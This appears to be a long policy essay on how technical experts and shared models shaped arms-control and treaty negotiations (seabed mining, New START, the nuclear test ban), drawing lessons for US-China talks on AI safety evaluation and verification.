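A single episode can damage several parts of a team's credibility at once. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that most American experts thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. He acknowledged that other experts disagreed, but did not say that they included the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists. After the invasion, American inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

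Few people have all five qualities. An engineer who has trained a frontier model knows things that a professor doesn't, but probably owns shares in the company that built it. A minister can commit a government but usually can't evaluate a model. Moniz and Salehi had both knowledge and authority in the Iran talks, but that combination is rare, so most governments have to assemble a team.

### The MIT seabed model

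In the 1970s several companies hoped to mine nodules rich in nickel, copper and cobalt from the deep ocean floor, outside any country's waters. Nobody had run such a mine commercially. The Law of the Sea conference had to decide what the companies would pay to a new international authority. In 1978 the United Nations listed these financial terms among the conference's "hard-core issues", and a negotiating group under Tommy Koh of Singapore took them up. According to Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), India, speaking for developing countries, wanted an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none.

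A team at MIT under J. D. Nyhart had built a computer model of a mining project. It calculated each year's cash flow and the company's rate of return from assumptions about costs, metal prices and taxes. Delegates could change a fee or a royalty and see the effect on the return.

The Indian fee fell due about five years before a mine would earn anything. A fee *F* paid *t* years before the first income, by investors who need a return of *r* a year, has to bring in

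*F* × (1 + *r*)ᵗ

by the time mining starts. At 15 per cent, $60 million becomes 60 × 1.15⁵, or about $121 million. When the Indian delegate saw how badly his fee would hurt a project, he agreed to reconsider it. But the model also showed that companies could afford some initial payment. The American delegates, who had relied mostly on the mining companies' own figures, changed their position too.

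The 1982 convention set an application fee of $500,000 and a fixed fee of $1 million a year. Once production began, it offered two payment options. One was a charge of 5 per cent of the value of the metals, rising to 12 per cent after ten years. The other was a charge of 2 per cent, rising to 4 per cent, plus a share of profits.

Developing countries trusted the model even though it came from an American university and a research programme with US government funding. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) explains that the MIT team had plainly not designed it for the conference. The team had built the American tax system into it and had written little about payments under a treaty. These flaws made the model look more independent, because someone trying to rig the talks would have built a model better suited to them.

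Koh reported that his financial experts could not have carried on "without an agreed framework of assumptions". Delegates did not have to agree on a forecast, since anyone could enter a high or a low nickel price and compare the results. This mattered because, as Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note in summarising Sebenius's study, the parties differed in their judgements of probability and their willingness to bear risk. Quaker and Methodist groups arranged seminars outside the formal sessions where delegates could question the modellers. The results were awkward for both blocs, so neither could easily dismiss the model as biased towards the other.

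The model also helped delegates save face. Sebenius (1982) observes in *The computer as mediator* that a credible model lets adversaries be "convinced" to leave an entrenched position without "conceding" to an opponent. An Indian delegate, for example, could give up his fee because of a calculation without conceding to the United States.

*The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) cites a warning about "the battle of the print-out", in which each party brings its own model to persuade, confuse or bully the others. It recommends that negotiators build a simple model together, which makes them state their private assumptions. The paper presents this as a reasoned hypothesis, not a research finding, and the seabed delegates did not build a model together. But a government can't go back ten years to start an unrelated project that would produce a trusted model, so a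 jointly built one may be the best substitute. In AI talks, delegations could begin with published methods for estimating training compute, which researchers devised for other purposes.

The Reagan administration voted against the convention in 1982 even though negotiators had agreed on the financial terms, mainly because it objected to the international authority's powers over mining. Sebenius had already warned that models may prove irrelevant when basic values or ideologies clash. Kikugawa (2009) describes the negotiations from the American rejection to the final agreement of 1994, which set aside most of the detailed payment terms.

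### Former inspectors in the New START talks

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010 after about a year of negotiation. It replaced the 1991 START treaty, under which the two countries had inspected each other's nuclear bases for fifteen years. Gottemoeller (2010), the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *Opening Statement* that several members of both delegations had experience implementing START, including its inspections. In a later speech, *Nuclear Policy and Negotiations in the 21st Century*, Gottemoeller (2014) recalled that these people had visited each other's missile and bomber bases many times and regarded each other as professionals. They worked alongside people who had operated the weapons.

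*Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) gives the Russian side, drawing on leaked American cables and the writings of Anatoly Antonov, the chief Russian negotiator. Semenov generally favours the Russian position, and Gottemoeller was trying to win votes for the treaty in 2010, but their accounts agree on most of the terms.

Years of practice had shown both sides which parts of START were useful. START provided for about 150 kinds of notification, of which the two countries actually used about 30. New START has 42. On inspections, the Americans wanted 22 a year, fewer than START's 28, and the Russians first offered 10. To show that the American number was less modest than it looked, the Russians calculated a load factor:

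load factor = maximum inspections per year ÷ number of sites open to inspection.

START allowed 0.44 inspections per site each year. The American proposal would have more than doubled that rate to 0.92, because far fewer sites remained, while the Russian offer would have lowered it to 0.29. The two sides settled on 18 inspections a year.

**Telemetry** is the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. START had required the parties to share it, partly to check a limit on how much weight their missiles could lift. The Americans wanted to keep sharing it. The Russians replied that neither side's draft limited lifting capacity, so there was nothing for the data to verify. Russia would also have revealed more, because it was testing new missiles and the United States was not. It suspected the Americans of using the data to improve their missile defences.

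The Russians were right on the technical point. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, told the Senate in 2010 that the United States did not need telemetry to monitor compliance with the new treaty. Semenov says the Americans persisted because of the Senate. After senators visited the talks, Gottemoeller was instructed to do her best to get telemetry into the treaty. Russia agreed in exchange for clauses on the link between offensive and defensive weapons. The parties share data on no more than five launches a year, and the country that conducts the tests chooses which ones. An American delegation that insisted on a technical need would have lost credibility with specialists who knew there was none, but it could still ask for telemetry as a political favour and offer something in return.

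**Unique identifiers** are permanent serial numbers on individual weapons. The Americans worried most about mobile missiles, which are carried on trucks and easy to hide. They offered to give up their permanent monitoring post at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk if Russia numbered its mobile missiles, gave 60 hours' notice when one left the factory, and installed a camera at the rail exit. Only Russia had mobile missiles, and a Russian general had already found that 2 of the 17 articles and 23 of the 135 definitions in the first American draft covered them. Russia would accept serial numbers only if they applied to every part of both arsenals, including American submarine missiles.

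The treaty therefore puts a number on every long-range missile and heavy bomber, and every notice that one has moved includes its number. Inspectors can compare the number on a missile with the records. Gottemoeller regards this as a major advance. The Russian demand for equal treatment produced a better check than the original American request because the resulting system covers more weapons.

**Warhead inspections** changed because the rule for counting warheads did. START counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had been tested with. New START counts the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, actually on each missile, and inspectors can look at a missile to check the declared number. Hosts may cover the cones to protect their design. Under START, covers had sometimes prevented American inspectors from confirming the count, so the New START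 negotiators knew that covers could be a problem.

The negotiators could not find a workable way to count the weapons actually assigned to bombers. The Americans proposed counting those in storage at bomber bases. Antonov foresaw that the storage areas would also contain items outside the treaty, that the hosts would cover these, and that inspectors would suspect cheating. A host could also move the missiles away before the inspectors arrived. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Gottemoeller gave the Senate a different explanation. She described the rule as a compromise between counting no warheads, since neither country keeps its bombers loaded, and recognising that bombers have a nuclear mission.

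The delegations also disagreed about how much detail to write down. A Russian colonel who co-chaired the inspections group pointed out that inspections under another European agreement worked well with fewer rules. The Americans wanted more detail but admitted that the detail in START had sometimes created ambiguities. Gottemoeller later said that imprecise language can "come back to haunt you", but that an inspector also needs room for judgement.

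Semenov attributes the speed of the talks mainly to political will, which former inspectors could not have supplied. Their credibility with the Russians also did not carry over to Washington. Paula DeSutter, who had overseen verification at the State Department under President George W. Bush, argued that the treaty had not solved the problem of covers. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed.

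### Who went to Geneva in 2024

American and Chinese AI negotiators had no such shared history when they met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as a mismatch in which American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials and the talk drifted to trade. Asia Society blames both sides' lack of technical capacity, and says generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran the American side.

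The official list fits the Asia Society account better. According to the White House, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Chhabra trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian. The Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, but also from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the main planning agency. On paper, China sent officials from at least as many agencies that deal with technology as the United States did.

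The list names only agencies and the two American leaders, so some model evaluators may have attended. The Commerce Department, for example, housed the US AI Safety Institute. But the list doesn't show that the Americans were the technical side, and a science ministry may send administrators rather than scientists. MacCarthy and Schonander may still be right that the Chinese officials steered the conversation towards politics.

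The 2026 dialogue could have the same problem. It grew out of trade talks led by the US Treasury, which has little AI experience and few AI staff. MacCarthy and Schonander advise sending senior officials with qualified specialists from the agencies that do the work. After a rumour in the summer that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most powerful officials, Triolo similarly said that such authority helps only if both sides also bring real expertise in AI and cyber security.

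### Those who know and those who decide

Asia Society's expertise-authority gap exists in both governments, but in different forms.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has the largest group of model testers in government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, tests models for nuclear dangers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, has cyber specialists and influence.

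China has no equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy.

| Body | What it could contribute | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
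| CAISI | Tests of models from the leading American companies | Relies on voluntary agreements and can't block a release |
| NNSA | Classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 | Specialises in nuclear and radiological risk |
| NSA | Cyber expertise and political weight | As a spy agency, awkward to send to early talks |
| CnAISDA | Contacts with Chinese laboratories that test models | Does no testing itself and has no authority to negotiate |
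| CAC | Power over which AI services reach the public | Concentrates on content, data and algorithms |
| NDRC | Influence over chips and data centres | Is not mainly a technical agency |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Diplomatic experience | Can't assess frontier models or direct other ministries |

The American gap widened in 2026. The White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the new executive order. A Chinese negotiator who hears a CAISI finding now has to ask whether CAISI was free to publish a different one, and whether anyone in the White House will act on the finding it did publish.

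In China, the foreign ministry draws on outside expertise, especially from Tsinghua University. Its diplomats can agree to a principle, but more powerful bodies control the companies, the chips and the army. Asia Society thinks the dialogue itself may push Beijing to concentrate model testing in a few stronger institutions.

A delegation can narrow the gap before the talks. It can give its evaluators a written mandate, require ministries to respond to their findings, and bring someone who can call the head of government. New START worked roughly this way, with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the armed forces involved from the start. CAISI's experts cannot provide the authority themselves, however good their tests are.

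### Company experts

The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Governments need these experts, but information from companies can mislead negotiators. In the seabed talks, American delegates who relied on the mining companies' figures misjudged what those companies could afford.

A listener doesn't have to ignore an interested expert. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring device works, and let *p* be the probability that the listener gave this beforehand. If the engineer would say so with probability *a* when the device works and *b* when it doesn't, the listener should now believe it with probability

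*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the probability *p* that the device works is 0.5, and the probability that an engineer says it works is *a* if it does and *b* if it doesn't. Let *a* be 0.9. If the engineer's company sells the device, *b* might be 0.8, and the claim that it works raises the probability only to 53 per cent. If the engineer is independent and *b* is 0.2, the same claim raises it to 82 per cent. But if the company's engineer admits that the device does not work, the probability that it fails rises from 50 to 67 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a sales pitch.

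In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories seem to be speaking against their own interest, because slower development could cost their employers money. Some skepticism is still warranted, since a company that is ahead loses less if all its rivals slow down too. The letter is also better evidence that insiders are worried than of what their models can do, which another government would want to test for itself.

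Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage.

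The charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford lawyers and testers that a small competitor can't, and Amodei also wants to keep the chip controls that hold back Chinese rivals. But the plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and a waiting period most hurts whichever company is closest to the next model. Sacks is a technology investor, which is a reason to discount his objection too. We can't tell from either man's motives whether the dangers are real, but outside testing, which Amodei's plan includes, would help us find out.

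Beijing has even less opportunity to check. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, the model that had alarmed both governments, and in June Washington restricted foreign access to its successor, Mythos 5. Both decisions had good security reasons, but they prevent Chinese experts from repeating the most important American tests. When Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, many in Washington interpret this as a request for American technology.

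Company engineers are probably most useful as witnesses. They can explain how a system works and what a proposed check would expose, while government laboratories or outside evaluators repeat the measurements. The company engineers should declare their shareholdings, and engineers from competing companies should get a chance to challenge their claims. A company that drafts the threshold for its own models will be tempted to set it just high enough that they fall below it.

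### Can experts change what governments want?

Some political scientists think experts can influence how governments see their interests, as well as supply facts. Peter Haas set out this idea in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An *epistemic community* is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Leaders turn to such people for advice when they face a problem they don't understand. The experts explain what is at stake and which options exist, and some take government jobs. If the same network advises several governments, those governments may come to define their interests in compatible ways.

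In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* applied this to nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s a group of American strategists and scientists developed the view that rivals could make war less likely by limiting weapons that encouraged a first strike. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and the ideas reached Soviet scientists through private meetings. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the American argument that missile defences would drive an arms race, but in 1972 Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences.

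Critics doubt that the experts caused such changes. The Soviet Union also had reason to sign because it wanted to avoid an expensive race against better American technology. Sebenius, replying to Haas in that issue, treated an epistemic community as a coalition that still has to win a bargain. Its members may agree on what would benefit everyone, but governments also fight over who gets the larger share. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) examined the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the theory's supporters often cite, and found that policymakers and intermediaries framed the science to suit their arguments. Governments also choose their experts. A leader who wants a treaty can find scientists who say it is verifiable, and an opponent can find others who disagree, as seismologists discovered in the nuclear test ban talks.

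AI experts fit Haas's definition only partly, because many fear catastrophe but they disagree about what counts as proof. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a permitted Soviet missile from a banned one. AI has no comparable measurement that predicts harmful behaviour, and methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The paper concludes that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research. Researchers should help to develop the measurements, but the MIT modellers had most influence when they answered delegates' questions and stayed out of the bargaining.

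### Unofficial dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists have kept talking while talks between their governments stopped and started. Prominent researchers from both sides signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that experts from OpenAI and Anthropic had also met Chinese counterparts privately in Geneva in 2023.

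These meetings have shown that leading researchers in both countries share some concerns. They have also created contacts that an official delegation could use, since several of the Chinese participants belong to CnAISDA's member institutions. China's national safety framework of September 2025 covers weapons misuse and loss of control, which overlap with the red lines, though the dialogues may not have influenced the framework.

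Neither government has adopted the red lines as a binding rule. Participants can't commit their governments, and Asia Society reports that US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. Another obstacle is that the US has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the better Chinese testing institutions, on a trade blacklist.

People also learn much less about each other from signing a statement together than from working together. MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange of technical practices. It could begin with evaluators from both countries running the same tests on an open Chinese model and explaining any differences in their results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn whose measurements to trust.

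## How scientists changed what counted as verifiable in the nuclear test ban talks

In the summer of 1958, while their governments were still far from a treaty, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists compared measurements to learn whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. Their successors were still arguing about that question in the 1990s. MacCarthy and Schonander now recommend roughly the same kind of early technical exchange for AI evaluators.

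Fear of fallout had made a test ban popular. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. In September 1957 the United States exploded a small bomb called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), under the Nevada desert. All the radioactive debris stayed in the rock. Testing underground would end the fallout, but other countries' aircraft could no longer collect debris as evidence of a test, so those countries would have to rely on the shaking of the ground.

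### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends waves through the rock. The fastest are P-waves, which squeeze and stretch rock much as sound does air, and seismologists can locate the source from their arrival times at several stations. It is harder to tell whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake. Richards and Zavales (1996) note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those from the Rainier nuclear test.

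In 1958 the experts accepted only *first motion* as a way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore rules out a bomb. But the first movement is often tiny, and it can be hard to detect because the ground is never completely still.

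### Agreement in Geneva

When the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, Washington and Moscow disagreed about its purpose. President Eisenhower had called technical studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but Washington meant the studies would show whether a treaty was possible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent only three junior observers.

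Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, describes how the scientists sometimes settled arguments with data. Soviet scientists relied on theory to claim that listening posts could pick up explosions in the air at long range. Three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, and the Soviet side accepted the Western text with minor changes. The Soviet side also agreed, after weeks of delay, to let foreign observers join flights over Soviet territory to collect debris. But the Americans damaged their own case on another point when one of them said the United States had blocked the radio signal from an explosion, then had to admit that the bomb had been 75 feet underground. The Soviet scientists found this very funny and never fully accepted later evidence that such shielding could work above ground.

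The experts disagreed most about the size of the monitoring network. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of underground events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 events a year for inspectors to investigate. Everyone accepted a system based on Penney's plan.

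The experts had reached agreement partly by raising the size of the smallest explosion the system had to detect from one kiloton to five. They could use their instruments to work out how many stations each threshold required, but not how large a secret test a government could tolerate. They also left open who would order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto.

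### New data undercut the estimate

Almost everything the experts knew about underground explosions came from the Rainier test. In October 1958 the United States held another series of tests, Hardtack II, and two of the underground shots gave useful seismic data. The waves were only about 60 per cent as strong as expected from Rainier, and the first motion was harder to see.

A group of American seismologists concluded that what the Geneva experts had said about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows that senior officials were uncertain when they met that December. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, said that further tests might move the estimate up or down. He added that the data had changed the chance of identifying an explosion but had hardly changed the chance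 of detecting one. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight the controls had to be. A Pentagon official thought random inspections would protect the country fairly well.

The officials decided to show the Soviet delegation the data before the press obtained them. But the Soviet side refused to consider the results, saying that the instruments were not the type specified in Geneva. They also had a political reason to object, because if tests were harder to identify, more inspectors would be needed on Soviet soil.

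Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several assumptions. Romney thought the world had about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when it has about 7,500, and he underestimated how small an event the network could detect. He also seems to have used a formula from Nevada to convert yield *Y*, in kilotons, into magnitude *m*:

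*m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*.

By this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to 19 kilotons. Later measurements showed that it corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries waves better. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold, though it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Neither side knew then that, if they had signed, the limit would have been about four times stricter in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

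### Hiding a bomb in a large cavity

Early in 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, described *cavity decoupling*, a way to cheat on a test ban by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and melts the rock around it, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the walls spring back without lasting damage. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 30-kiloton bomb would look like 100 tons of explosive. A US government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely.

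Soviet officials were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva late that year, Soviet scientists eventually conceded that it was valid but said nobody had proved it would work in practice. The working group ended without a joint statement, and each of the three delegations attached its own views to the report.

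Experiments supported the theory of decoupling but not the largest factors it predicted. Scientists set off pairs of chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine, one in a cavity and one packed into the salt. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* reports that decoupling occurred. The theory had predicted a decoupling factor of about 100. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) compares later calculations with the two best-measured nuclear tests in cavities.

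| Test | Set-up | Calculated reduction | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, Mississippi, 1966 | 0.38 kilotons in a salt cavity left by a 5.3-kiloton test | about 125 times | about 72 times |
| Azgir, Kazakhstan, 1976 | 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across | 50 to 65 times | 12 to 15 times |

The signal from Sterling was therefore about as strong as a five-ton explosion's, so a cavity can hide a small bomb well. The Azgir bomb was too big for its cavity, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Properly hiding even a five-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 73 metres wide and 900 metres underground. A state could blast such a cavity out of salt, but that first explosion would have to be 14 to 20 times larger than the one it wanted to hide.

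The National Research Council later concluded that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons by reducing their signals 50 to 100 times. Nobody had these measurements in 1959, so a senator who heard that signals could be reduced 300 times could reasonably ask how any network would catch a careful cheat.

### Three inspections or seven

On-site inspections were supposed to deal with the events that seismologists could not identify. The number that each side would accept changed several times.

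| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted in the Soviet Union | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

The number of inspections the United States asked for fell as seismology improved. In 1959 it started a research programme, Project Vela, which soon began setting up a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations. By 1962 better records had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size a year. But the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Kennedy administration still disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed.

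No comparable discovery explains the Soviet numbers. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Moscow had said since 1959 that the quota was a political matter, and it regarded inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time. Premier Nikita Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections in December 1962, believing that an American negotiator had said so few would be enough. President Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten.

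American and Soviet officials met ten times in January 1963 to narrow the gap. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks records that the Soviet side provided a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and that the two sides exchanged data on background noise at possible sites for automatic stations. The Soviet Union ended the talks on 31 January. The United States then lowered its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would still allow no more than three. In March, The Harvard Crimson reported that the US government considered seven necessary because the Soviet Union might otherwise conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

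**An illustration.** Suppose seismologists cannot identify 70 events a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. The chance that three inspections catch at least one test is

1 − (65 × 64 × 63) ÷ (70 × 69 × 68) ≈ 20 per cent.

The same method gives a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one test with seven inspections, and an 82 per cent chance with the 20 that Washington originally wanted. If better seismology left only 15 unidentified events, still including the five tests, three inspections would have a 74 per cent chance and seven would have a 98 per cent chance. In this example, three inspections with good seismology are much more likely to catch a test than seven with poor seismology.

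Real inspectors would improve their chances by going where the signals looked most like an explosion, or where satellites had spotted new roads and drilling equipment, rather than choosing at random. But a cheat would also plan ahead, perhaps by testing just after a nearby earthquake. Inspectors might also fail to recognise a test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported an estimate that a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles, and Scoville warned that proving a violation might require drilling many hundreds of feet for radioactive material. If inspectors recognise only half the tests they visit, seven random inspections of the 70 events have a 23 per cent chance of success, only slightly better than three inspections that never miss a test.

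Whether a 20 or 42 per cent chance of detection is adequate depends on who is judging it. A Soviet leader who dreaded exposure might not risk a one-in-five chance of it, while an American senator who thought that five small tests could give Moscow a better warhead might reject a treaty whose monitoring would probably miss all of them. Each would also have to consider that, without a treaty, both countries could test as often as they liked.

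### The treaty of 1963

In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and withdrew his offer of inspections. The American delegation in Moscow included one seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said their own seismologists were all away or unavailable. Western governments had long feared that a ban without strict controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST (2016), an American diplomatic history association, but the treaty they signed does not mention verification.

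Richards and Zavales think a complete ban would have lacked the votes in the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted an American number of inspections. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial treaty only on condition that the US kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, several countries together carried out more than 1,500 such tests.

Seismologists found a much better way to identify explosions just as the diplomats gave up on banning all tests. An earthquake sends much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion with equally strong P-waves does. James Brune and colleagues reported in 1963 that the surface waves from most of the earthquakes they studied were 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions. Lynn Sykes and colleagues later showed that 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more could be identified as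 earthquakes because they were deep or at sea. Comparing the surface waves with the P-waves was enough to classify the rest. By the late 1960s seismologists could therefore tell explosions from earthquakes as Washington had wanted in 1963, but a treaty banning all tests was still almost thirty years away.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon had first proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits.

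The technical dispute now concerned the size of explosions. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a test there looks smaller than an equal one in Kazakhstan. Under later formulas given by Richards and Zavales, a legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has the same seismic magnitude as one of about 470 kilotons in Nevada. American analysts knew they had to correct for this, but in 1977 a scientific panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate any Soviet test. As a result, some legal tests near the limit looked like violations, and from 1981 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

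American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. It does not mean that a state can safely test at 300, because the chance that such a test will measure 150 or less is under one in 40. Analysts could also combine different kinds of seismic wave. If *n* independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, their average is accurate to within a factor of

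*F* = 2^(1/√*n*),

or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Officials went on telling Congress that the factor was two.

The Nixon and Ford administrations considered accuracy to within a factor of two good enough, since a series of illegal tests would show up and a single one would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration considered it inadequate, even though the methods had since improved. Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in this dispute, because both worked for organisations that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But some of their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a complete ban. He wrote in 1988 that some people in government welcomed long discussions of irrelevant monitoring techniques as a way to delay a ban.

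### Experiments on each other's test sites

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August, so the scientists measured background noise and recorded earthquakes and distant explosions. They found quiet sites and rock that carried seismic waves well, which make small tests easier to detect. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet authorities had the instruments switched off during the tests.

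The stations made it hard to argue that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test site, although they changed no treaty. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official American stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no data from there. The following year a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up a larger network, with about 20 stations planned.

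**The Joint Verification Experiment.** The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. CORRTEX requires the testing country's help before the explosion, so it cannot measure secret tests. A small error also matters, since misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a yield near 150 kilotons.

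In August and September 1988 each country set off one explosion at its own test site and let the other measure it. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured a legal 140. The CORRTEX result was within the 30 per cent error claimed for the method, and a congressional research office had already concluded that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

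This experiment affected the 1974 treaty. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests as well as seismic recording inside the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The US government had already stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" in its annual compliance report. But President George H. W. Bush said he would consider further limits only after a trial period for the new rules, and he didn't specify how long that would be.

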